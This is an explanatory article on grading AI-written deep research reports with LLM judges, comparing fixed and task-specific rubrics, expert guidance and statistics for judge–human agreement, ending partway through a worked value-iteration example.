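# Grading deep research reports with rubrics, expert guidance and LLM judges

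## Research reports written by AI and how a language model grades them

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question in ordinary language, searches the web in many steps and writes a long report with citations. Commercial products made the format popular. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced one that works through hundreds of online sources and produces a report in tens of minutes that would take a person many hours. OpenAI says that since February 2026 users can also connect their own applications, limit the search to sites they trust, and interrupt a run to redirect it.

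The agent works in a loop. It drafts a plan, splits the question into smaller ones, queries a search engine, reads the results and revises the plan until it has enough to write. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of these systems, divides the process into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. Designs differ, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds them converging on this cycle. Runs can be long, and *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, notes that a single attempt at a question in training often takes hundreds of searches. Some newer systems divide the work between agents. Liu (2026) describes one in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*. Several planning agents refine a research plan, other agents investigate and draft their own sections in parallel, and the system then reviews the assembled report and revises particular passages.

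Research reports written by AI are fairly long. The ones that Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* average 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or over 5,000 English words.

Earlier tests of web-searching agents used questions with one right answer, so they could be graded with an answer key. BrowseComp asks for short facts that are hard to find and easy to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that this method does not work for long reports with many claims. For the benchmark *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had specialists rewrite difficult exam questions as requests for reports, removing whatever gave the answer away. The rewritten requests no longer have an answer key, because two good reports may choose different evidence and put it in a different order, and a bad report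 may reach the right conclusion by a worthless argument.

Writing a model report and counting the words that other reports share with it also doesn't help much. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of measure on news summaries, which are far shorter and more uniform than research reports. One common version, ROUGE-L, correlated with human ratings at only 0.165, where 1 is perfect. Word overlap works better where convention fixes the form of an answer, as in German law exams, but research reports have no such form.

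### The LLM judge

The usual solution is to have another language model, called an LLM judge, grade the reports. An LLM judge follows instructions, whereas a conventional marking program uses an answer key. In *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) attribute the method's spread to the cost and short supply of human graders.

The judge is often a general-purpose model with a long prompt. DEER, from LG AI Research, has 50 report-writing tasks. Its prompt contains the original request, the full report, a rubric and expert guidance, which is a specialist's list of what a good report on that task must contain. A rubric is a list of statements to check a report against, and each separately scored statement is a rubric item. DEER has 101 items, grouped under broad dimensions of quality such as structure or style. The judge gives each item a whole-number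 score from 1 to 10, or "N/A" where the report offers nothing to assess, with a short justification. The prompt asks the judge to cite concrete deficiencies in the report and rules out a general list of pros and cons. The judge returns its answers in a structured format so that a program can read them and average the scores.

A judge can also read one report and give it a single overall score. This takes only one judgment per report, but the scores tend to shift when someone swaps the judge model for another. Alternatively, the judge can read two reports on the same task and pick the better one. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) expected these comparisons to be more stable and better at catching small differences. However, the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so sixteen systems answering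 one task produce 16 reports to score but 120 pairs to compare. A comparison also doesn't show whether either report is any good. Either format can include a reference answer. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a reference, it accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems in 3 of 20 trials, compared with 14 of 20 with the plain prompt.

A judge has less to decide at each step when it checks one rubric item at a time. Peng and colleagues give the judge a report and one item and ask only whether the report satisfies it. They chose yes-or-no answers because people can label these reproducibly, whereas with a graded scale they disagree about what a 6 means. DEER scores its items on a graded scale, so some of that disagreement remains.

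The method dates from 2023. In March, Liu and colleagues posted G-Eval, in which GPT-4 received a task description and a criterion such as coherence, wrote its own evaluation steps, and filled in a form with a score from 1 to 5. GPT-4's scores for summaries had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier metric. In June, Zheng and colleagues gave the approach its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions. GPT-4's preferences matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people's preferences matched each other. Both studies used texts that a person can read in a minute or two.

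### What an expert's grade costs

Expert grading of research reports is slow. Han and colleagues had two specialists grade each of 45 reports for DEER, and each reading took an hour and a half on average, or about 135 hours in total. DEER's main results cover 16 systems on 50 tasks, which makes 800 reports. Having one expert read each of them would take 1,200 hours, or thirty full working weeks, and every new batch of systems would need more expert time. The automatic evaluation costs roughly $0.50 to $1.00 a report, or $400 to $800 for all 800, including a separate check of each report's claims against its sources.

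The comparison understates the gap, because the experts gave only one overall number per report while the judge scores every item. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 person-hours to label 2,458 yes-or-no verdicts twice and settle the disagreements, or about twelve minutes per verdict. About a third of those verdicts concerned the much longer working records of coding agents. Experts can realistically grade only a sample, which can be used to check whether the judge can be left to grade the rest.

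### Measuring agreement

Several statistics measure how closely a judge's grades resemble an expert's, and the same judge can look much better or worse depending on which one is used. As an invented example, suppose an expert and a judge grade the same five reports from 1 to 10.

| | Report A | Report B | Report C | Report D | Report E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
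| Judge | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely the pairs of grades fit a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. The numerator is found by multiplying, for each report, the expert's difference from the expert's mean by the judge's difference from the judge's mean, then adding up the products. The denominator is the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. Here r is 14 / √(20 × 10), or 0.99.

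Spearman correlation, ρ, is the same calculation on ranks instead of grades. The expert and the judge put the five reports in the same order, so ρ is 1. Pairwise agreement is the share of report pairs that both put in the same order. Five reports make ten pairs, and all ten match. If the judge had swapped its grades for reports C and D, the three figures would drop to 0.92, 0.90 and 90%.

The judge grades three points too high on average, and it gives a 6 to a report that the expert considers worth a 2. It still looks nearly perfect on the three statistics, because adding the same amount to every grade changes neither the linear relationship with the expert's grades nor the order of the reports.

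The intraclass correlation (ICC) can register it. *Metric Hub* (2026) defines the ICC as the variance between the things graded divided by the total variance, which is the share of the spread in grades that comes from real differences between reports rather than from differences between graders and noise. Researchers do not always distinguish between its versions. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement and counts a grader's generosity as error; for the table above it is 0.43. ICC(3,1) measures only consistency, so a constant offset between graders does not lower it, and here it is 0.93. A k in place of the final 1 means that the figure describes the average of all the graders together. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so ICC(2,k) is higher than ICC(2,1), at 0.60 here.

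Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the grades were shuffled at random among the reports. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffling would give. For numerical grades, disagreement is the squared difference between them. In the example, the observed disagreement is 9.4 and the expected disagreement is 11.7, so alpha is 0.19. The agreement figures calculated so far from this one set of grades range from 0.19 to 1.

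The same pattern appears in real data. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) used a judge to count errors in summaries of mental health records. The judge ranked the summaries much as a human annotator did (ρ = 0.768), but it reported 4.3 errors too many per summary on average, and the ICC for absolute agreement was 0.105. In one summary it reported 100 errors, of which the annotator upheld five. The paper concludes that the judge is good for ranking and triage but unfit for measurement. Human reviewers in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) also agreed on which systems were better, but some consistently gave higher marks than others. Their alpha was therefore only 0.43 to 0.47 on the three datasets, while their overall ICC(3,k) was 0.888.

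Which figure to look at depends on what the grades are for. Ranking systems only requires getting their order right. But if a report must score at least 7 before anyone relies on it, the scores themselves must be accurate, and the judge in the table would pass four out of five reports where the expert would pass one. Rank correlations are also unstable in small samples. With three reports and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

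Yes-or-no items can also mislead, because raw agreement can be high even when the judge misses most failures. Suppose the same expert and judge check the five reports against a checklist of 20 items each, most of them easy, for 100 verdicts in all. The expert finds 90 items satisfied and 10 not. The judge accepts all 90, but also accepts 8 of the 10 that the expert rejected. Raw agreement is 92%, only slightly above the 90% that a judge would get by answering "satisfied" every time without reading anything.

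Balanced accuracy removes the advantage by averaging the share of satisfied items labelled correctly (100%) and the share of unsatisfied items labelled correctly (20%), which gives 60%. The judge that reads nothing gets 50%. Peng and colleagues use balanced accuracy for this reason.

Macro F1 is a similar measure, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. F1 for one label is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the judge's verdicts with that label are right) and recall (how many of the items that deserve the label receive it), so it is low if either is low. Here F1 is 0.96 for "satisfied" and 0.33 for "unsatisfied", which gives a macro F1 of 0.65.

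Cohen's kappa, κ, corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept their own proportion of yeses but assigned them at random. The expert says yes to 90% of items and the judge to 98%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.884. With observed agreement of 92%, kappa is 0.31.

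Raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is, even when the two labels are equally common. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.51, roughly what an even split between two labels produces, although the paper attributes the gap to the dominance of one category. Kappa is unstable when nearly all items have the same label, because chance agreement is then so close to observed agreement that small changes can move kappa a lot, sometimes below zero, as *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) found with its legal ratings. In the checklist example, catching one more unsatisfied item would raise kappa from 0.31 to 0.44.

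Kappa also works on graded scores, where it can show that a judge disagrees with people even when its scores correlate well with theirs. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) had 54 models mark short answers against reference answers. The scores from 36 models correlated with human scores at 0.80 or better, but only 27 of those models had kappa scores showing that they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

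### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same report the same grade when run again, and valid if its grades are correct. Reliability is much easier to test because it requires only a second run and no experts, so it is tempting to use it as a substitute for validity.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that a judge can give consistent scores that agree poorly with human ones. Two small judge models each graded 300 short answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100. The first gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the second did so for 92.3%. Their scores had correlations of 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human graders, and were 23 and 9.5 points too high. The judges were small, old models and the answers came from an even weaker one, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges. But any judge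 can be consistently wrong, because if it misreads the rubric the same way each time, it will repeat the same error.

Agreement between several different judge models is better evidence than a rerun of the same judge, but it still measures only reliability, and the models can all miss the same things. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that reliability figures may describe the set of responses graded while appearing to describe the judge. A judge that is typically off by one point looks reliable on reports whose true grades run from 2 to 9, but very unreliable on reports that all deserve a 5 or a 6.

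Grades can also be invalid because the rubric leaves something out. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, split reports into individual claims and compared them with the evidence the agents had retrieved. Strong systems omitted key evidence and attributed claims to the wrong sources while their rubric scores stayed stable, a problem that rerunning the judge would not have revealed.

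When a report has no answer key, expert grades are the closest thing to a correct grade, but experts disagree. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers graded each of 45 long answers to German law problems without knowing who or what had written them. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. An LLM judge came within 10.8 points of the reviewers' average and correlated with it at 0.76, but at only 0.64 on answers written by language models, which are the kind that matter for deep research. Whether 0.76 is a good result depends on how well one reviewer's grades predict another's, so studies of LLM judges should compare the judge's performance with inter-expert agreement, meaning how closely two human experts grading the same report agree.

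## Fixed rubrics and rubrics written for each task

An LLM judge can grade a report with a fixed rubric or a task-specific one. A fixed rubric is a single set of items used for every report, whatever its subject. A task-specific rubric is written for one task and used only there. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, makes a similar distinction between criteria that are valid only for the task at hand and criteria that come from professional standards and stay the same across tasks.

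DEER has a fixed rubric. ResearchRubrics, a benchmark from the data-labelling company Scale AI, has a different rubric for each of its 101 tasks.

### Building DEER's rubric

Han and colleagues started from existing rules for human writers. They collected reporting guidelines, style manuals and codes of ethics from 20 fields. They count 80 listings, although the numbers in their table add up to 84. The collection includes PRISMA, a guideline for reporting systematic reviews of medical research, along with NASA's systems engineering handbook, the *Chicago Manual of Style* and the US Federal Rules of Evidence.

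A panel of people who had built deep research systems and reviewed academic papers then looked for recurring requirements. They merged those that overlapped and generalised those specific to one field. For example, a clinical trial protocol has to define who is eligible, an engineering specification has to define the system's boundary, and US securities rules define what a company must disclose. DEER combines these into one subdimension called scope, which measures whether a report makes clear what it includes, leaves out and assumes.

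Han and colleagues cite PRISMA for 13 of their 25 subdimensions, so their rubric probably leans towards the conventions of scientific review articles.

The panel grouped the 25 subdimensions into seven dimensions. It added the last two, on the use of outside information, to suit how deep research agents work.

| Dimension | Subdimensions | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| Request fulfilment | Completeness, scope, helpfulness | LLM judge |
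| Analytical soundness | Quantification, reasoning | LLM judge |
| Structural coherence | Introduction, body, conclusion, sections | LLM judge |
| Format and style | Report format, writing quality, paragraph quality, readability | LLM judge |
| Ethics and compliance | Sensitive topics, safety and impact, balance of perspectives | LLM judge |
| Information sufficiency | Evidence coverage; amounts of claims, citations and references | Automatic source check |
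| Information integrity | Factual claims, citation support, reference support, quality and diversity | Automatic source check |

Independent experts reviewed the draft. Han and colleagues report ten experts from six fields, but also describe two reviewers per field, which would make twelve. The reviewers passed or failed each criterion, considering whether it mattered in their own field, was defined too vaguely, or repeated another criterion. Only criteria that passed went into the final version.

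This check was fairly narrow. The reviewers came from six fields, computer science, artificial intelligence, biology, chemistry, mathematics and psychology, so no historian or philosopher reviewed a rubric that DEER also uses for history and philosophy. The reviewers could confirm that the criteria looked sensible, but testing whether the scores separate good reports from bad ones requires graded reports.

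The panel then divided the 16 subdimensions graded by the LLM judge into 46 criteria, and those criteria into 101 rubric items. The 66 coverage items check whether required content is present wherever it should be, and the 35 quality items check how well the report handles it. For instance, one criterion is whether a report addresses the consequences of what it proposes. One of its coverage items reads "Potential side-effects or limitations must be discussed where essential", and one of its quality items requires that each impact "be analyzed with adequate detail".

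Han and colleagues wanted items this small because a broad instruction such as "assess the reasoning" leaves the judge a lot of freedom. The judge may look at only part of the report, consider only a few aspects of reasoning, or dwell on superficial ones, so different judges will grade different things. Small items reduce this freedom, but the judge still has to decide when side effects are "essential" and how much detail is "adequate", and both depend on the subject. The items probably could not be much more definite, because the same 101 have to work for a report on the convergence of an algorithm and for one on a historical question.

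DEER's rubric has also changed, from 130 items under 40 criteria in the first preprint to 101 items under 46 criteria in the version published at the 2026 ICML conference. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

### ResearchRubrics

For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people write 2,593 rubric items, called "criteria" in the paper. Each task has 20 to 43 criteria. The tasks range from historical analysis and technical documentation to business planning and everyday consumer questions.

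Three people worked on each task. The first wrote the request and a draft rubric, the second sent back comments until both were satisfied, and the third did a final independent review. None of the criteria came from a language model, because Sharma and colleagues worried that people who only correct a model's draft stay too close to it. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per task.

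They use "expert" more loosely than DEER does, to mean someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is good at designing and evaluating tasks. These experts chose subjects they were familiar with but didn't necessarily specialize in, so a rubric for a historical question might come from an engineer who knows some history.

The criteria fall into six categories: explicit requirements, implicit requirements, synthesis of information, use of references, communication quality and instruction following. Implicit requirements are things a well-informed reader would expect without asking. For example, a good explanation of a medical treatment includes side effects and costs even if the request doesn't mention them.

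Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Weights of 4 or 5 mark mandatory criteria, without which an answer is fundamentally flawed, and smaller positive weights mark things that are good to have. Negative weights go to criteria that describe a fault, such as a factual error or an irrelevant digression, so a report that "satisfies" one of these loses points. The judge decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). The score for the task is

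score = (sum of weight × verdict over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights).

A perfect report gets 1. A report with enough faults can fall below 0.

Sharma and colleagues tested three commercial deep research agents. Google's Gemini came first with 67.7%, followed by OpenAI's with 66.4% and Perplexity's with 56.6%. When they counted partly satisfied criteria as failed, all three scores dropped by six to eight points, but the order stayed the same.

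### Agreement with human graders, and how to word an item

Sharma and colleagues compared nine human annotators' verdicts on the 303 reports with those of three LLM judges: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the only possible verdicts were satisfied and not satisfied, macro F1 ranged from 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the judge and the agent that wrote the reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score. The best human agreement was still 12 to 17 points higher. Judges and people disagreed less often about mandatory criteria than about optional ones, and slightly more often about references and synthesis than about other categories.

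With three verdicts, the macro F1 was only 0.53 to 0.57, which is 16 to 22 points lower than with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit makes grading ambiguous without making it more discriminating. They may be right, but the drop is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because adding a third verdict can lower the score by 17 points on its own. A judge guessing at random among equally common verdicts would score 0.50 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three.

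They also tested whether the wording of the criteria affects agreement. Many criteria contain short examples in brackets, such as the name of a study or policy that would count. In the first test, a language model removed only the examples. In the second, a language model rewrote each criterion as one sentence of about 100 words, adding definitions, examples and boundary conditions. The macro F1 figures for two verdicts were as follows.

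| Reports by | Original criteria | Examples removed | Expanded by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.724 | 0.696 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.760 | 0.733 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.721 | 0.709 | 0.528 |

Human-written examples helped a little, by one to three points, or about three to four points with three verdicts. They may help because a criterion like "cites relevant legislation" leaves the judge to decide which laws are relevant, and naming one or two gives it something to look for. The grading prompt also states that the examples are correct but not exhaustive, which should stop the judge from rejecting a report that cites a different law.

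Automatic expansion did much more damage, lowering the judge's score by about 20 points to not far above the 0.50 expected from random guessing. Sharma and colleagues take this as proof that automatic expansion cannot replace human curation, and they recommend short, precise criteria.

However, the expansion prompt told the model to add any information that might be missing, but included only the text of the criterion and not the request it belonged to. The model therefore had to guess what a good answer to an unseen question should contain. An expanded criterion also usually requires more than the original did. If the annotators had judged the reports against the original wording, as the set-up suggests, some of the new disagreement arose because the judge and the humans were applying different criteria. The test is good evidence against expanding finished criteria without context, but it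 is much weaker evidence about models that write criteria with access to the task and its sources.

Several newer benchmarks work in that second way. In *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a program builds trees of related facts from Wikipedia and turns each relation into a rubric item, which yields 44,102 items for 144 tasks, or about 306 per task. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) also produces rubric items for each financial question without experts. ResearchRubrics needed 28 hours per task, so rubrics of this size would be impractical to write by hand.

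### The argument over the two designs

In arguing for a fixed rubric, Han and colleagues mainly criticize benchmarks such as DeepResearch Bench, where a language model writes new criteria for each task. They doubt that these criteria include everything an expert would consider important. They also argue that when criteria change with the task, they cannot show whether a system has the same weakness across tasks. This second objection applies equally to criteria written by people, such as those in ResearchRubrics, and for that reason they rate ResearchRubrics as only partly interpretable in their comparison of benchmarks.

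*DeepResearchEval* (2026), however, argues that reports differ too much between tasks and fields for one rubric to be enough. For example, a report on the policies of several countries should choose useful indicators and compare the countries directly. These qualities matter in political analysis, but a rubric item about them would be pointless for many other tasks.

To weigh each argument, suppose a town council asks an agent whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The agent's report is well organised and recommends the switch. It compares purchase prices and fuel costs, describes a similar town that has already switched, and explains how to sell the old buses. But it leaves out the cost of chargers at the depot, ignores the range that batteries lose in winter, and assumes without evidence that the batteries will last as long as the buses. It also doesn't mention that its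 figures cover only the town's own routes, not the school buses.

A task-specific rubric in the style of ResearchRubrics might contain these five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares costs over the whole life of the buses (e.g. purchase, energy, depot chargers) | +5 | Partially satisfied | 2.5 |
| Estimates the range lost in winter | +4 | Not satisfied | 0 |
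| Describes a town of similar size that has switched | +3 | Satisfied | 3 |
| Covers the disposal of the diesel buses | +2 | Satisfied | 2 |
| Assumes without evidence that batteries last as long as the buses | −4 | Satisfied | −4 |

The positive weights add up to 14 and the points to 3.5, so the report scores 25%.

Suppose that a judge who knows little about buses grades the same report on five general items, from 1 to 10. It gives 9 for the introduction, 9 for the use of technical terms, 8 for completeness, 6 for the discussion of side effects and 3 for scope, for an average of 7. The earlier grade would serve the council much better, because whether a bus can finish its route in January matters more than whether the report has a good introduction.

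The general rubric does have an item that should catch the omissions, since a report without winter range or chargers is incomplete. But like other generic items, it works only if the judge already knows what the report should contain. A transport engineer applying the same item might give the report 3 instead of 8. DEER therefore gives the judge expert guidance for each task, so DEER as a whole is not purely a fixed-rubric design, and every new task still needs some of a specialist's time.

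Even the engineer's lower score would only reduce the average from 7 to 6, and it would barely change an unweighted average of 101 items. The task-specific rubric handles this better because its writer can give winter range a weight of 4.

The task-specific rubric also has no criterion about scope, so the report loses no points under it for leaving out the school buses, while the fixed rubric gives it a 3. A report could also solve the problem in a way the rubric's writer didn't anticipate. If it recommended leasing buses from a company that guarantees the range and replaces the batteries, it might reasonably leave out the winter estimate and still lose the points for it.

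### What can be compared between tasks

A fixed rubric lets developers compare an agent's scores across reports. If the same agent also wrote about 49 other subjects and scored 3 or 4 for scope on most of them, the developers would see the pattern and know what to work on. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern across DEER's tasks, where deep research agents scored particularly low on scope because their reports often failed to specify what they covered and what they assumed. The winter-range criterion can't reveal a pattern like this because it doesn't apply to reports on other subjects, such as medieval trade.

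Overall scores from task-specific rubrics have a related problem. If the agent gets 25% for the bus report and 60% for the one on medieval trade, the bus report may be worse, or its rubric may be stricter. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of practical research tasks, divides the points a report earns by the points available for that task, then averages over tasks. Liu does the same with ResearchRubrics scores. This stops a task with 43 criteria from counting for more than a task with 20, but it doesn't correct for one rubric being stricter than another.

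This doesn't matter much for ranking agents if they all answer the same 101 tasks and face the same criteria on each, because a hard rubric is then equally hard for all of them. But task-specific rubrics are a worse fit for a team that wants to know why its agent loses points.

Sharma and colleagues recover some of this diagnostic value by labelling every criterion with one of their six categories. They report that implicit requirements and synthesis together make up 45 to 50% of the agents' failures. This breakdown is useful, but coarser than one by shared item. The figure is also a share of all failed criteria, so it depends on how many criteria of each kind the writers included. If half of a rubric consisted of implicit requirements and an agent failed every category equally often, half of its failures would be implicit ones. Implicit criteria are among the most common in the benchmark.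 The failure rate within each category would be a fairer guide to what agents find difficult.

They also label each task by the number of topics it combines, the number of reasoning steps it requires and how open-ended it is. Scores fell as the number of dependent steps rose. Longer chains of reasoning may well be harder for the agents, but the task writers may also have written more demanding criteria for those tasks.

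Fixed rubrics also don't make scores fully comparable across subjects, because the meaning of an item shifts with the subject. Stating the scope takes a line of assumptions in a mathematical proof but may take a page in a report on a town's transport policy. Some items don't apply to some reports, and DEER leaves those out of the average, so two reports may be graded on different items. Han and colleagues found that agents scored higher in engineering and psychology than in history and physics. The scores alone don't show whether the agents are weaker in history and physics, the items are harder to satisfy there, or the judge is stricter. A shared item is a reasonable way to find a weakness that appears in nearly every field, but a poor way to measure small differences between fields.

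### Combining general and specific items

Each kind of rubric misses things that the other catches, so an obvious solution is to use both. *Dr. Bench* (2025), originally called RigorousBench, does this with items written by people. Han and colleagues count 48 general items and an average of 13 more for each task. In their comparison, it is the only benchmark besides DEER that gets full marks for interpretability, because the general items provide a shared basis for diagnosis. Under this approach, the bus report would lose points for its missing scope statement and, if someone had thought to include an item for it, for the missing winter range.

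*DeepResearchEval* automates the task-specific part of the rubric. It grades every report on coverage, insight, instruction following and clarity, and a language model adds dimensions for each task and sets the weight of every dimension. This saves human labour, but the weights vary from task to task, so the overall scores combine the four general dimensions in different proportions.

A combined rubric still depends on whoever chooses the task-specific items. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much that choice matters. It sorts 3,079 Chinese financial research reports into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate and what they are worth. For each type, it extracts the analytical questions that experts repeatedly ask about different companies, such as which capabilities give an oil and gas producer an advantage over its competitors, and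 under what conditions that advantage can last.

The median expert report covered only 54% of the questions for its type. Wang and colleagues then graded ten agents again, using only the questions that one source report had covered. The agents' scores rose by 10.5 points, and their ranking changed considerably. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.60 between the new ranking and the full one. If there were no ties, 9 of the 45 pairs of agents swapped places. This is an indirect test of task-specific rubrics, because the experiment selected questions from a finished rubric instead of writing a new one from each report. But it suggests that a rubric based on one expert's report, as in DeepResearch Bench II, can reward agents for sharing that expert's interests.

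RubricAtlas falls between the two designs. All tasks of one type share a rubric, so reports on different oil companies are graded on the same items, but the items are still specific enough to require named competitors and comparable figures. A report that gives an industry average instead of naming competitors gets no credit for the comparison. The items are also grouped under larger questions, because Wang and colleagues are concerned that a flat checklist can reward a report for mentioning production, reserves and costs even if it never works out what they mean for the company.

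Two LLM judges agreed fairly well with each other on these items (Cohen's kappa 0.71). They agreed less well with the first author, a finance graduate student who labelled 300 items without seeing the judges' answers (0.49 and 0.43). More specific items did not remove the gap between judges and people. Writing such items also requires a large supply of expert writing on the same kind of question. The median type in RubricAtlas draws on 30 reports, which is feasible in finance because institutions publish research on many companies in much the same form.

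## What experts add to the rubric

In DEER, a specialist writes the expert guidance for each task, so it doesn't need existing expert reports as RubricAtlas does. The guidance fills about a page in the published example.

### From exam question to expert guidance

Han and colleagues took their 50 tasks from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that specialists in many subjects wrote to test language models. Each question comes with an answer and an explanation. To decide how many questions to take from each subject, they sorted 5,842 requests from users of an internal deep research system by topic. They left out questions that proved too difficult for LLM-based evaluation in a preliminary test, so DEER doesn't show how well guidance works on the questions that LLM judges find hardest.

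For each question, an expert with a master's degree in the field, or equivalent expertise, reads the question, answer and explanation and identifies the concepts and theories they depend on. The expert then writes a request for a report about those concepts. The request gives the subject and some directions about scope, comparisons and issues to address, but leaves out specific answers, factual conclusions and proofs because the agent should work them out for itself. A second expert from the same field checks that the request isn't too narrow, requires specialist knowledge to answer, has a concrete scope and doesn't hint at the conclusion.

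The expert writes the guidance together with the request, leaving out optional content and preferences about style. Some requirements follow directly from the request, and others come from the concepts behind the original exam question. The expert writes each requirement as a statement that a reader can check against the report. The second expert then looks for omissions, repetition and ambiguity, and the two revise the list as needed.

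The guidance therefore restores part of the answer key that the request lost. The agent never sees it, but the judge does.

### How the judge uses the guidance

The statements in the guidance affect the grade only by changing how the judge scores the 101 rubric items. The clearest case is the general item on completeness, which defines a complete report as one that contains everything in the request and the guidance. If a report explains a required element less well than the guidance requires, the judge has to treat that element as missing. For the report on electric buses, the guidance would list winter range and depot chargers, so a judge could see that the report lacked them even without any knowledge of buses.

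Han and colleagues print a shortened version of the prompt for one dimension, request fulfilment. The prompt gives the guidance "absolute priority", and the judge must apply every relevant statement in it to each item. If the report doesn't meet those requirements, the judge can't give a score in the top two bands (7 to 10), so the highest possible score is 6, whatever the report's other strengths. The judge also must not use standards from outside the rubric and the guidance.

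### The value-iteration example

The task that Han and colleagues print in full comes from the theory of decision-making. A Markov decision process models someone making a series of choices. In each state, the decision-maker picks an action, receives a reward and moves to another state with some probability. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives after k steps by γ^k. The value of a state is the largest total of discounted rewards the decision-maker can expect from there.

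Value iteration is a way to calculate these values. It starts from any guess V and improves it over and over with the rule

new V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s,a) + γ × Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ],

where R is the reward, P is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all the states s′. The method converges geometrically if its error shrinks by at least a constant factor in every round.

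The requested report on when this happens should define the key concepts, examine the roles of rewards and discounting, analyse theoretical and practical factors, discuss where convergence may fail, point out open questions, and include examples. The guidance based on this request has 12 statements, shortened here.

| | What the report must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Define a finite-state decision process and the update rule in consistent notation |
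| 2 | Prove that the update is a contraction with factor γ |
| 3 | Apply the Banach fixed-point theorem and show that its conditions hold |
| 4 | Show that bounded rewards of any sign preserve the contraction, and prove that unbounded rewards can violate it |
| 5 | Derive the rate of convergence and a bound on the error |
| 6 | Analyse edge cases, including symmetric, asymmetric, zero and unbounded rewards |
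| 7 | Assess whether the sign or symmetry of the rewards matters, and prove that it does not |
| 8 | Analyse rounding, reward scaling and stopping rules, with a case that goes wrong |
| 9 | Construct a case that does not converge geometrically |
| 10 | Explain how the discount factor and the size of the rewards interact |
| 11 | Give examples in reproducible detail, including random seed control |
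| 12 | Discuss limitations and whether the result extends to related methods |

An update is a contraction if applying it to any two different guesses brings them closer together by at least a fixed factor. The Banach theorem guarantees that repeating such an update leads to the same solution from any starting point, if the space of possible guesses has no gaps.

A judge with this list can catch faults it might otherwise miss. Suppose a report runs value iteration on a few small problems, plots the falling error and concludes that the method converges geometrically. If the report is clear and well organised, a judge with only the general items might give it an 8 for reasoning. Statements 2 and 3 require a proof, so the guidance gives the judge a definite reason to mark it down.

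Statement 8 covers a fault that is harder to notice. Programs often stop when two successive rounds differ by less than some threshold. Suppose a single state pays a reward of 0.001 in every step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the threshold is 0.01. The true value is 0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.1. Starting from 0, the first round gives 0.001, a change smaller than the threshold, so the program stops at 1% of the true value. Most readers would miss this fault in a report that recommended the stopping rule without a warning.

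Statement 9 requires a counterexample, which can be simple. If the single state gives a reward of 1 and there is no discounting (γ = 1), every round adds 1 to the value, so the process never converges.

The list also reflects the exam question. The request mentions rewards only briefly, but statements 4, 6, 7 and 10 are mainly about them, and statement 9 refers to the range of rewards for which convergence is guaranteed. The original question probably asked for that range. A report might claim that rewards must lie between 0 and 1, which sounds plausible to anyone who has seen that convention in textbooks. The guidance lets the judge recognise the claim as false.

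### When the guidance is wrong

Statement 4 contains a mathematical error. To see it, take two guesses, V and W, update both, and compare the results in one state. For any particular action, the difference is

[ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ] − [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) W(s′) ] = γ Σ P(s′|s,a) [ V(s′) − W(s′) ].

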